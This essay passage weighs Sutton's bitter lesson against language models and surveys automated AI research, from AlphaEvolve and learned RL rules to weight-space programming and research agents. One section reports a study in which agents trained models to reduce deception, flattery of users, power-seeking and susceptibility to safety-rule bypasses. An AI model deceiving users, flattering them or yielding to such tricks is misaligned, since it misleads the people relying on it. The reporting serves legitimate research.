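Large language models seem to support the bitter lesson in that they use compute on a scale no earlier method could, but they also take in an enormous amount of human knowledge and improve as developers add more. Sutton told Patel that this is the early stage of the pattern the lesson describes, when putting in knowledge "feels good". The internet is finite, while a system that learns from its own actions can keep acting to get more data. He therefore expects such systems to overtake language models, which would be another example of the lesson. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he thinks people will come to see language models as a "momentary fixation of the world".

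Sutton also argues that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth that the learner can later check. A chess program can start from a human's guess that a position is winning, because the outcome of the game will show whether the guess was right. A language model learns what a person would say next, and Sutton thinks it has no way to find out from an ordinary conversation whether it said the right thing. A model can predict how someone will respond if you ask it to, but Sutton doesn't count this as a real prediction, because the model's weights stay the same when it turns out to be wrong.

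Patel suggested starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton again conceded that this could work in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad".

### Patel's reply

Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, begins by strengthening Sutton's case. Companies use most of a language model's compute to run it for users, and the model learns nothing while it runs. If Sutton's lesson is about using compute effectively, this is a terrible waste. Even the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (the initial training on text) uses environments that people built to teach particular skills.

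But he rejects the sharp line between imitation and reinforcement learning. He describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, in which the reward depends on how well the model predicted the token. The mathematics supports him up to a point. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the token the human writer used. A trial-and-error learner that earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of *p*, so it follows the gradient ∇p. Pretraining follows the gradient of log *p*, and

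∇ log p = ∇p / p.

For a single token, imitation and trial and error push the weights in the same direction, but imitation pushes harder when the model gives the right token a low probability. If that probability, *p*, is one in a million, trial and error takes about a million guesses to get its first reward, while imitation provides the right token immediately.

The equivalence no longer holds when one action affects the next. In pretraining, the rest of the passage stays the same whatever the model guessed. As Sutton put it, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." I think Patel is right that the two kinds of learning can share most of their machinery, but pretraining, unlike the other kind, doesn't teach a system what its own actions lead to, as Sutton argues.

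Patel also argues, more practically, that reinforcement learning has to start with a model that sometimes succeeds. An untrained network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular 100-token proof once in 10^470 attempts. Many different proofs might be correct, but far too few to make success likely. A pretrained model that succeeds once in 100 attempts starts earning rewards almost immediately. Patel borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels will run out, but no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo also began with human games and still became superhuman. Patel thinks that with enough scale, human data does little harm but stops helping much.

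### Using human data without imitating it

The AI researcher Rishabh Agarwal distinguishes between using human data and imitating it. Suppose you have the game records of two chess players, one who opens brilliantly and blunders in the endgame, and one who opens badly and plays the endgame brilliantly. A program that imitates them will reproduce a mixture of their strengths and blunders, but one that uses the same games to learn which positions lead to wins could combine the first player's openings with the second's endgames and beat both players.

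In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and his former student David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, make a related distinction about rewards. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it tasted good. Both judgements come from people, but only the second measures the result of using the recipe. A system that learns from the expert's judgements can't discover a good recipe that the expert would wrongly reject.

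Agarwal's distinction weakens Sutton's objection to human text. A laboratory notebook records what happened when somebody mixed two chemicals, which is useful evidence about the world no matter who wrote it down. But pretraining uses this evidence poorly, because it rewards the model as much for predicting a rumour as for predicting a measurement. The distinction also does not increase the supply of notebooks.

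### What checkable tasks can settle

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers offers a partial test of this dispute. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so a computer can verify every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started with around 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also cite developers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who rewarded a language model for correct answers and found that it developed problem-solving strategies nobody had taught it.

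So far, these results count against Sutton's claim that a human starting point always turns out badly, because both systems still improved by trial and error after starting from human proofs and text. But AlphaProof generated a thousand proofs for every one it received from people, as Sutton would have hoped. The results also don't include the comparison that matters most for his forecast, with a system that started without human data and had just as much compute. AlphaZero was roughly such a system in Go. For language models, researchers could vary the amount of pretraining text and see whether its benefit shrinks, or even turns negative, as they add reinforcement learning.

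Sutton's further defence is that mathematics has known rules, as board games do, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". Success at olympiad problems is therefore weak evidence of whether a language model could learn an unfamiliar job by doing it. Programming is an intermediate case, since tests can check much of the code but not whether a client will like the result.

Patel himself points out another weakness. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens on a problem and get back a single verdict, right or wrong. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

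H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average attempts per success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.00002 bits |

So even in the best case, the model gets one bit of information from a very long piece of work. Sutton answers that a learner should use everything it observes as well as the reward. If it constantly predicts what will happen next, each observation can correct its model of the world. Patel agrees that an AI would need this, and suggests a language model could perhaps do it by choosing when to fine-tune itself on what it has seen. He is agnostic about whether that would work, and says researchers have told him the most naive version doesn't.

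### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo mastered games. In the era of human data, language models became general by learning from text. They expect an era of experience to come next, and propose four changes to combine the generality of language models with the earlier programs' ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

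- An agent would live in one long stream of experience and keep adapting for months or years, where a chatbot today carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next.
- It would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation.
- Its rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores for a language tutor.
- It would be free to invent ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language.

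The obvious worry is that somebody has to choose the rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If you asked to get fitter, it might reward the agent for changes in your heart rate, sleep and daily steps, then adjust the mixture if you said you were unhappy. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

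The paradigm shift that Silver and Sutton describe is in where the data come from. Every part of their approach is still learning, and they also want agents to plan with a learned model of the world, which is search. In 2025 they thought that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. By the time Sutton launched Oak Lab in 2026, he was asking for fundamentally new ideas.

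The proposal does challenge a different part of the bitter lesson, the idea that progress follows from more compute. A Go program generates its experience by computing, so a laboratory that doubles its computers can play twice as many games. But a health assistant learning how a new routine affects someone's sleep over six months has to wait six months. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial can't finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI that improves itself. Many copies of an agent could gather experience in parallel and share it, but progress would then depend on how many people use the agent as well as on how much compute its owner has.

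Simulators would avoid the wait, but Sutton distrusts the ones people build. In the Sequoia Capital interview he called training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because any world a program generates is tiny compared with the real one. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that human experts have to decide which synthetic data are good. When a host brought up self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build and repair the simulator. He wants agents to learn their own simulators, which they could correct as soon as a prediction failed.

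### Oak

The OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's own design for such an agent. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps by which the agent builds abstractions. Suppose a household robot runs OaK.

1. It constructs a feature of its experience, such as whether the kitchen door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
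3. It learns an option that does this, by walking to the door and pushing.
4. It learns a model of where the option leaves it and what happens on the way.
5. It plans with that model, treating "open the kitchen door" as a single move.

The last step could greatly reduce the amount of search. If fetching a cup takes 60 small movements with ten choices for each, there are 10^60 possible sequences. If the robot can fetch it with a sequence of three options, choosing from ten each time, there are only 1,000.

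All parts of the agent keep learning, but ordinary networks are bad at learning continually. If you train a network on one new example at a time, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the software company Cursor avoids this by updating its code-completion model on large batches of data from many users. But that doesn't help somebody who wants to teach their own copy of a model something specific.

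Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", and the first part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size. Standard training changes weight *i* by αδxᵢ, where δ is the error, xᵢ is the input to that weight and α is a step size that all the weights share. In Sutton's older algorithm IDBD, each weight has its own αᵢ, which changes according to

log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ.

Here θ is a small constant and hᵢ is a fading record of recent corrections to that weight. αᵢ grows if the corrections keep pointing the same way, because the weight is lagging behind, and shrinks if each correction tends to reverse the last, because the weight is being adjusted to noise. In a program that predicts ice cream sales from the temperature and a coin toss, the weight on the coin toss should soon almost stop changing. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his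 own* reports that Oak Lab has extended the algorithm to neural networks, and that in the company's own tests the extended algorithm found the real pattern where standard training fit the noise.

The second part is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the usual way of computing the corrections to a network's weights. It starts from random weights, and Sutton says training gradually uses up the variety they provide. His version keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful. He calls this "generate and test", which is also how Feigenbaum described DENDRAL.

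Oak therefore looks more like search and learning than a language model does. It searches for features and when it plans, and learns everything else. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton wants agents to handle variation, evaluation and selection on their own, and says that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its outputs. That criticism applies to a network that only imitates, but much less to one that developers have connected to a proof checker and trained on its verdicts.

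Oak would end the separation between training a system and using it. It could still include pretraining, which Javed said is fine in any amount as long as learning continues afterwards. That is much closer to Patel's position than Sutton's remarks suggest. But Javed doesn't think Oak's methods would work on an existing model, because the network has to start learning how to learn at the beginning, so somebody would have to train a new one.

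You could object that the five steps are Sutton's own theory of how a mind forms abstractions, and his essay warned against building in how people think they think. He would reply that Oak specifies only a procedure and leaves the agent to learn the contents, such as doors and cups. This is reasonable, although many theories in cognitive science could be defended the same way. If a simpler learner eventually scaled better than the five steps, the bitter lesson would count against Oak.

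Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Although the power target is low, the goal relies on the same falling price of computation as the rest of Sutton's argument. Javed says the goal is impossible with current memory chips. If 2,000 watts would be enough today, the hundredfold improvement per decade that Sutton assumes would make it plausible within ten years. These are the plans of a new company, and neither founder has shown that the methods work in a large network.

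### Byrnes and Sutskever

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its bearing on AI safety, expects a sharper break. In *Foom & Doom 1* he revisits an old scenario in which a small team uses very little compute to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less. He doesn't think language models will become superintelligent, but he expects a brain-like learning algorithm to do so. The idea is attractive because brains already do something similar, as when a child learns to talk and climb stairs without first reading an internet's worth of text.

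A common objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that were possible years earlier, but cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These comparisons are not very reassuring, since few people were trying hard to design a better suitcase. Still, an algorithm modelled on the brain would clearly be a learning algorithm, so the paradigm would survive in Byrnes's scenario, even though developers would not need a giant data centre to win.

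Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is vaguer about what comes next. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025 and another age of research from 2026. His main complaint, quoted by Kellogg in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also thinks the usual picture of AGI goes beyond human ability, because a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but learns any job quickly. One section of Patel's interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, is headed "SSI's model will learn from deployment".

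This is still learning. But if Sutskever is right, larger versions of current methods won't be enough, which counts against treating every advance as routine work. Sutton has a similar complaint about generalisation. He told Patel that gradient descent will find a solution to the problems in the training data, but that nothing in it favours a solution that also works on new ones, so researchers adjust the network until it generalises. "Nothing" is too strong, because even untrained language models tend to favour simple sequences, but he is right that people still do much of this adjustment.

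### A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency

Most of these proposals aim to improve sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. According to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, many forecasts assume that automated research will improve it roughly a thousandfold. That figure is plausible as a measure of the gap between language models and people. Patel says that language models usually train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, and 20,000 years would be a thousand times what a 20-year-old has had.

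A forecast that AI systems will soon pick up unfamiliar jobs as quickly as new employees do assumes that most of that gap will close. Forecasters should state this assumption, because the gain is far from guaranteed. The 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimated was in the use of compute, and a method can save compute without needing less data. The comparison with people also overstates the efficiency of the brain's learning algorithm. An immense evolutionary search prepared brains to learn, so some of a child's efficiency may come from inherited structure of the kind Marcus wants researchers to build in.

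Even a gain this large needn't count against the bitter lesson, because extra compute can sometimes replace data. In Dyna, an old method of Sutton's, an agent learns a model of its world and then practises inside it. If the agent takes 999 imagined steps for each real one, and the model is accurate, it might need about a thousandth as much real experience, though errors in real models would make the saving smaller. That saving would come from computation. Hand-built facts about each new job could save data too, but a thousandfold gain from them would be evidence against Sutton.

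### Whether a more efficient method opposes the lesson

Vladimir Nesov argues that a better technique is consistent with the lesson, because whatever beats today's methods with less compute will do better still with more. If a new method made each unit of compute 1,000 times as effective, a small company with one unit could match what used to take 1,000. But a large company with 10,000 units could copy the method and get the equivalent of ten million, so it would be as far ahead as before. Nesov estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build, which gives large companies plenty of time to copy the method. This happened with reasoning models, which every leading developer adopted soon after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

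*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise expects that any frontier laboratory that bets on a new paradigm could quickly give it huge amounts of compute. It says past paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after older methods had stopped improving with scale, and argues that laboratories won't risk the alternatives while language models keep improving this way. Javed also expects large companies to be cautious, but he is betting with his own small company that they will wait too long. He told Sequoia Capital that a new approach will almost certainly perform worse before it performs better, and that large companies are too locked into their products to accept that.

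Nesov's argument is persuasive about who would profit from a breakthrough, but it is weaker as a defence of the bitter lesson. He says that all "relevant" techniques will remain scalable, which nothing could contradict if a technique that stops scaling counts as irrelevant. Some techniques do stop scaling. The Performer, for example, fell further behind the plain transformer in larger models. Oak-style agents might hit a different limit if they learn mainly from real events, since a company with a hundred times as much compute can't make those events happen faster.

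A successful system that Byrnes's small team built with little compute would refute Sutton only if it didn't improve on a larger machine and the team could explain its abilities by what they had written into it. If the system did improve when they moved it to a data centre, it would be the most dramatic confirmation of Sutton's lesson so far.

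## What automated research has discovered so far

No automated researcher has yet produced a system that would refute Sutton in this way. Automated research has found better settings, new combinations of familiar techniques and a few new learning rules. Nearly all of these findings came from the same loop, in which a program proposes a candidate, a computer runs it, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and the program keeps the best candidates to build on in the next round.

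AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a typical example. The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program, usually a naive one, and an evaluator that scores programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model then "mutates" some of the better programs into new ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the pool, and that the system balances their scores against variety in features such as length and complexity. Without that balance, the pool could fill with near-copies of one program.

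People do much of the work before the loop starts. If you ask for the tightest packing of circles and forget to forbid overlaps, the loop will pile them all in one spot. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months uncovering such hidden constraints and finding scores that steered it towards valid answers.

### Four grades of discovery

The results differ in how far they depart from what people already knew. If the loop were improving an Othello program, for example, it could make four kinds of change.

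- Tuning: it raises the corner bonus from 25 points to 31. An ordinary numerical optimiser could have done the same.
- Recombination: it adds a count of legal moves and a faster search, both of which other game programs already have.
- A new learning rule: it invents an unpublished formula for adjusting the weights after each game. The program still learns, but in a new way.
- An outside method: it finds a formula that reads the best move off the board, with no looking ahead and no weights fitted to past games.

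To count as an outside method, a discovery should do a job that people now use search or learning for. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications than earlier methods. AlphaEvolve found it by searching, but the method itself works by algebra, like the multiplication trick that Minsky described. It is a discovery in mathematics and does not change the paradigm, because nobody was using learned systems to multiply matrices.

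### Architecture search and AutoML-Zero

In the late 2010s, automated research on neural networks mostly meant neural architecture search. Researchers fixed a template, such as a small cell repeated many times, and a list of permitted operations. A program then chose operations from the list and connected them. The usual score was the resulting network's accuracy on images it had not trained on.

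Suppose a cell has two inputs and four steps, and each step takes two of the outputs available so far and applies one of seven operations to each. There are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways to connect the steps and 7^8 ways to choose the operations, so there are about a billion possible cells. But all of them are stacks of familiar operations that gradient descent will train. If one cell in 100 is as good as anything a clever search would find, 300 random draws will include at least one such cell 95% of the time.

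Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that random search was a strong baseline, competitive with leading methods of the time. They also found no published method that anyone could reproduce exactly from search to final test, because none of the teams that released code had released their random seeds. Most papers reported only the best network found, presumably from one run.

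These results weaken Clune's use of architecture search as evidence that learned designs replace manual ones. The networks it found beat human designs, but much of their quality came from a template that people had designed, and the search recombined known parts.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an attempt to remove the template by evolving whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. People fixed little more than the set of instructions and the division of each program into separate parts for setting up the memory, making predictions and learning from errors. If each line of a ten-line program can be any of 100 instructions, there are 10^20 possible programs, and almost all of them do nothing useful. The system scored programs by their accuracy on small prediction tasks.

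In the first experiments, randomly weighted "teacher" networks labelled the data, and evolution discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. The setup favoured this result because neural networks had produced the labels. Partly to reduce this bias, the researchers switched to tasks that involved telling two categories of image apart. They also started some runs from an existing algorithm. On tasks with a risk of overfitting, evolution added something like dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. When the program had to learn quickly, evolution added a schedule that shrinks the training steps over time.

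Researchers already used all of these techniques, so as contributions to the field they are at most recombinations. AutoML-Zero is interesting because it started with so little. Its result is some evidence that gradient descent is easy to reach from other starting points, but the three-part form and the score meant that only programs that learned could do well.

### Learning rules that machines found

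Researchers have had more success by letting a system learn the learning rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person decides what the agent should predict, such as the value of a position, and how to correct the prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) let the system learn both.

Their agent has weights θ, which produce its actions and also a set of predictions that nobody has given a meaning. A second network, with weights η, looks at what happened and determines how θ should change. The updated weights θ′ therefore depend on η, and the chain rule shows how to improve the rule itself:

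∇_η J(θ′) = (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ ∇_θ′ J(θ′),

where J is the agent's expected reward. An inner loop trains agents with the current rule, and an outer loop adjusts the rule so that agents trained with it earn more.

The discovered rule included an alternative to value functions and a form of bootstrapping, which uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. TD-Gammon had already used bootstrapping, so that part was a rediscovery. The rule was trained only on toy environments but also worked on Atari games, though not as well as the best methods.

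Oh and another team at Google DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature* in December 2025. They trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a more varied set of environments. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives Disco57 a score of 13.86 on the Atari games, higher than any rule designed by people. The score averages the middle half of the results and, by the usual convention for these games, a human player scores 1. Since the rule had trained on those same games, its success on unfamiliar ones, including the dungeon game NetHack, is better evidence of how well it works. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* describes the results a little more modestly, as better than or competitive with the best on several benchmarks. The team also wrote special software, listed on the same page, because the outer loop's gradients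 take so much compute.

A learned rule for reinforcement learning is the best example so far of automated research finding a new learning rule. It did better than the rules people had refined for decades, and it improved further when it had more environments to learn from. This supports the view that automated research will vindicate the paradigm of search and learning. But the designers had already decided that agents would pursue reward and that gradients would adjust their weights, so the method could only find another way to learn.

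Language models now write learning rules as readable code. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search that starts from three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and evolves their components, giving most of the training time to promising candidates to save compute. The evolved programs learned better than the originals, and one succeeded at a task where the starting version failed. They combine familiar types of ingredients: error measures that resist outliers, targets that change during training, and schedules with memory. Separate searches arrived at similar combinations, which suggests that the gains were not due to chance.

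*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find VAD-CFR, a new algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. Programs for these games often keep a running total of regret for each action, meaning how much better it would have done than the action they chose, and favour the actions with the most regret. Many versions discount old regrets, and VAD-CFR makes the discount depend on how volatile the game has been. It beat the best existing algorithms in the tests. It can reasonably be called a new rule, although it is a small step from the old ones.

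### What coding agents change

A final score doesn't show whether a system found a new idea or only better numbers. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems much like AlphaEvolve on six mathematics problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds. A language model sorted every edit into one of nine types, and its labels agreed well with those of a person who labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the model's answers.

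The systems spent most of their effort on tuning, although other edits were more likely to help. A change to a program's structure had 1.55 times the odds of improving the score, and adding an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds. If an ordinary edit helps 20% of the time, these edits would help 28% and 47% of the time, respectively. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

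Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the gain in mathematics was tuning. They separated a program into a structure *s* and its adjustable numbers θ, and defined

Δ = f(evolution) − max f(s(θ)),

where f is the score, f(evolution) is the best score of the whole run, and the maximum is over values of θ with the structure held fixed. They approximated that maximum with a standard numerical optimiser and only 24 trials. A large Δ would mean that evolution had found a better structure. But when they took programs from the middle of a run, the optimiser matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. In one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached 0.521 and the optimiser reached 0.886.

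The early rounds may still have mattered, since they produced the structures that the optimiser started from. The test also used only mathematical problems. Even so, the result is a good reason to suspect that the later gains in such runs are mostly tuning, whatever reasons the language model gives for its edits.

On the contest problems, the agents tuned their programs against public test cases, but scores on the contest's private cases sometimes moved in the opposite direction. On one problem, one system's program gained 1,606 rating points in private tests, while another's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

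The same doubts apply to autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer, and a fixed measure of loss or efficiency determines whether each change was worthwhile. The runs are short, so the agent can try many ideas. The company Prime Intellect ran a larger search of the same kind over ways to train a small language model quickly, and reported beating the human record it used as a baseline. These set-ups suit tuning and recombination. An agent that abandoned the transformer would probably score badly for a long time before it scored well.

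ASI-Arch, a group of language model agents that propose, code and test new network designs, is the most ambitious of these systems in its claims. Its developers announced in 2025 that it had discovered more than a hundred state-of-the-art designs and compared this to AlphaGo's achievement. The comparison is doubtful. The agents worked on linear attention, a family of substitutes for the transformer's attention that need less compute, and tested their designs in small models. The Performer, an earlier design from that family, fell further behind the plain transformer as models grew. Until someone trains the new designs at several much larger compute budgets, they count as recombinations that work in small models.

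### Networks that a language model writes directly

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a working network in a single reply, without running any code. They call this weight-space programming. It seems to fall outside the search-and-learning framework because the network is never trained. In response to the study, Romero predicted in The Algorithmic Bridge that models will rework networks with no human involved.

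Their main example was a simplified version of Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. Astra had the game's source code and the layout of a network with 20,486 weights. The network it wrote scored 517. A network the researchers had trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 25. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They suspect that the trained network was a weak baseline, because another study reports about 679 for well-tuned PPO, though the set-ups may differ.

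Astra hadn't memorised a network. When Goworek and colleagues turned the game upside down or swapped left and right, Astra's new networks averaged 515, while its network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on these versions. But they also found that the network is a conventional program expressed as network weights, only 815 of which are nonzero. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Two language models independently translated it into ordinary code, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

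This network doesn't search and learned nothing from play, yet it does a job that people often give to reinforcement learning. It strictly counts as an outside method, but not a new one. Programmers wrote rules like following the ball before learning took over, and the models' ordinary programs scored higher than their networks. An earlier model, Opus 5, wrote Breakout code that scored 580, while its networks scored only about 31. In 2026, a model became able to express the rule as weights too.

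Goworek and colleagues tested this explanation on a task for which nobody has a simple program. They asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without training data.

| Method | Digits recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Weights that Astra wrote | 50% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| The same network after ordinary training | 97% |

Astra used rough knowledge of what digits look like to write detectors for strokes and loops, which were far more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing. But a few lines of averaging code did much better because they used the data. Sutton's essay would lead you to expect this, since a person or a model can write down how to follow a ball but not what every handwritten 9 looks like.

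Starting from written weights also doesn't seem to help training. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested networks that models had written for unpublished games. These networks handled new levels better than networks trained on a few levels, because the source code revealed rules that those levels didn't show. However, a single ordinary PPO update destroyed most of one written network's success. The method has not yet become a useful way to combine human or machine knowledge with learning, but it might if training could build on written weights.

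The MIT team also had Astra repair an existing language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%, and that the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Russian article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) attributes most of the gain to the model repeating itself less. The share of answers that hit the length limit before they were finished fell from 93% to 33.1%. The same approach did not significantly improve a model that rarely repeated itself.

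Astra could run code and study the model's answers during this repair, and the successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business publication Инк. The edit may therefore have come more from trial and error than from understanding the weights. Either way, it is an unusually precise form of tuning. *WeightBench* (2026) found that models still can't reliably make such repairs without doing serious damage elsewhere.

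### Research agents with and without a score

Research agents can in principle do more than change a program or a set of weights, because they also read papers and choose which ideas to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had such agents try to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery of the user and giving in to tricks that get round a model's safety rules. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could propose any training method that took about half an hour on one graphics chip and didn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

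For each test, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

c = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and then took the geometric mean of *c* over three to five tests. If a method closes 50% of the gap on each of three tests, it gets 50%. If it closes 90%, 60% and none, it gets zero. This stops an agent from succeeding on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

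The agents reduced all ten faults, though on flattery the complete system closed less than 30% of the gap in some runs. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

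The comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the highest score would be roughly 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues note this caveat and present the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

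Most of the winning methods were familiar. On flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals trained the model on better answers of its own, and on power-seeking, 95% used preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one. The lock-in argument implies this kind of convergence. Having another model reject ideas that weren't novel enough partly corrected it, and the agents' best methods became more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well. On a broader audit of behaviour, one of these methods did much better and the other did worse. Even the novel methods were ways of training a network, as the task required, so the results count as recombination.

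In a paper first posted in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues described a test of automated research that had no score to optimize. They got the research questions from the researchers behind two unpublished conference papers. One question was about how to control the personas a language model adopts, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics chips to answer each question. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

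The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

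The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When their automated reviews found serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so more compute wouldn't have helped much here, even though a lack of it limits many other experiments.

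Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own approach to compare it with. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Other developers have submitted papers by AI systems to ordinary blind review. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Another system, Zochi, produced a paper with some human help that was accepted at a leading natural language processing conference. Such successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many papers failed.

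The difference between the two 2026 tests matters for the grades. Agents can improve a known kind of method when someone else has decided what counts as better. To find an outside method, they would have to notice that a whole approach is failing and start again, and the agents in the second test were weakest at this.

### Why the list of outside methods is empty

The table sorts the results by how far they departed from known methods.

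| Result | What people fixed | What the system could change | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of Qwen | The model and test problems | Any weights | Tuning |
| Autoresearch | A small transformer and its score | Training code | Tuning and recombination |
| Architecture search | Cell template and operations | Choice and connection of operations | Recombination |
| AutoML-Zero | Basic operations and the three-part form | The whole program | Recombination |
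| ASI-Arch | Linear attention | Network design | Recombination |
| RLDiscover | Three existing algorithms | Their components | Recombination |
| Alignment agents | Models, tests and training time | Training method and data | Recombination |
| VAD-CFR | Games and regret-based learning | Update code | New rule, narrowly |
| Disco57 and Disco103 | Reward, gradients and environments | The learning rule | New rule |
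| Astra's Breakout network | Game code and network layout | All the weights | Old outside method |
| Agents on unpublished questions | The research question | The whole study | No usable method |

Automated research has not yet discovered a new machine learning method outside search and learning, mainly because of the search spaces it was given. Most of the systems, including Disco57, could only produce a network to train or a rule for training one, so an outside method wasn't among the candidates. When people gave AlphaEvolve problems in pure mathematics, where the candidates included an algebraic method, it found one.

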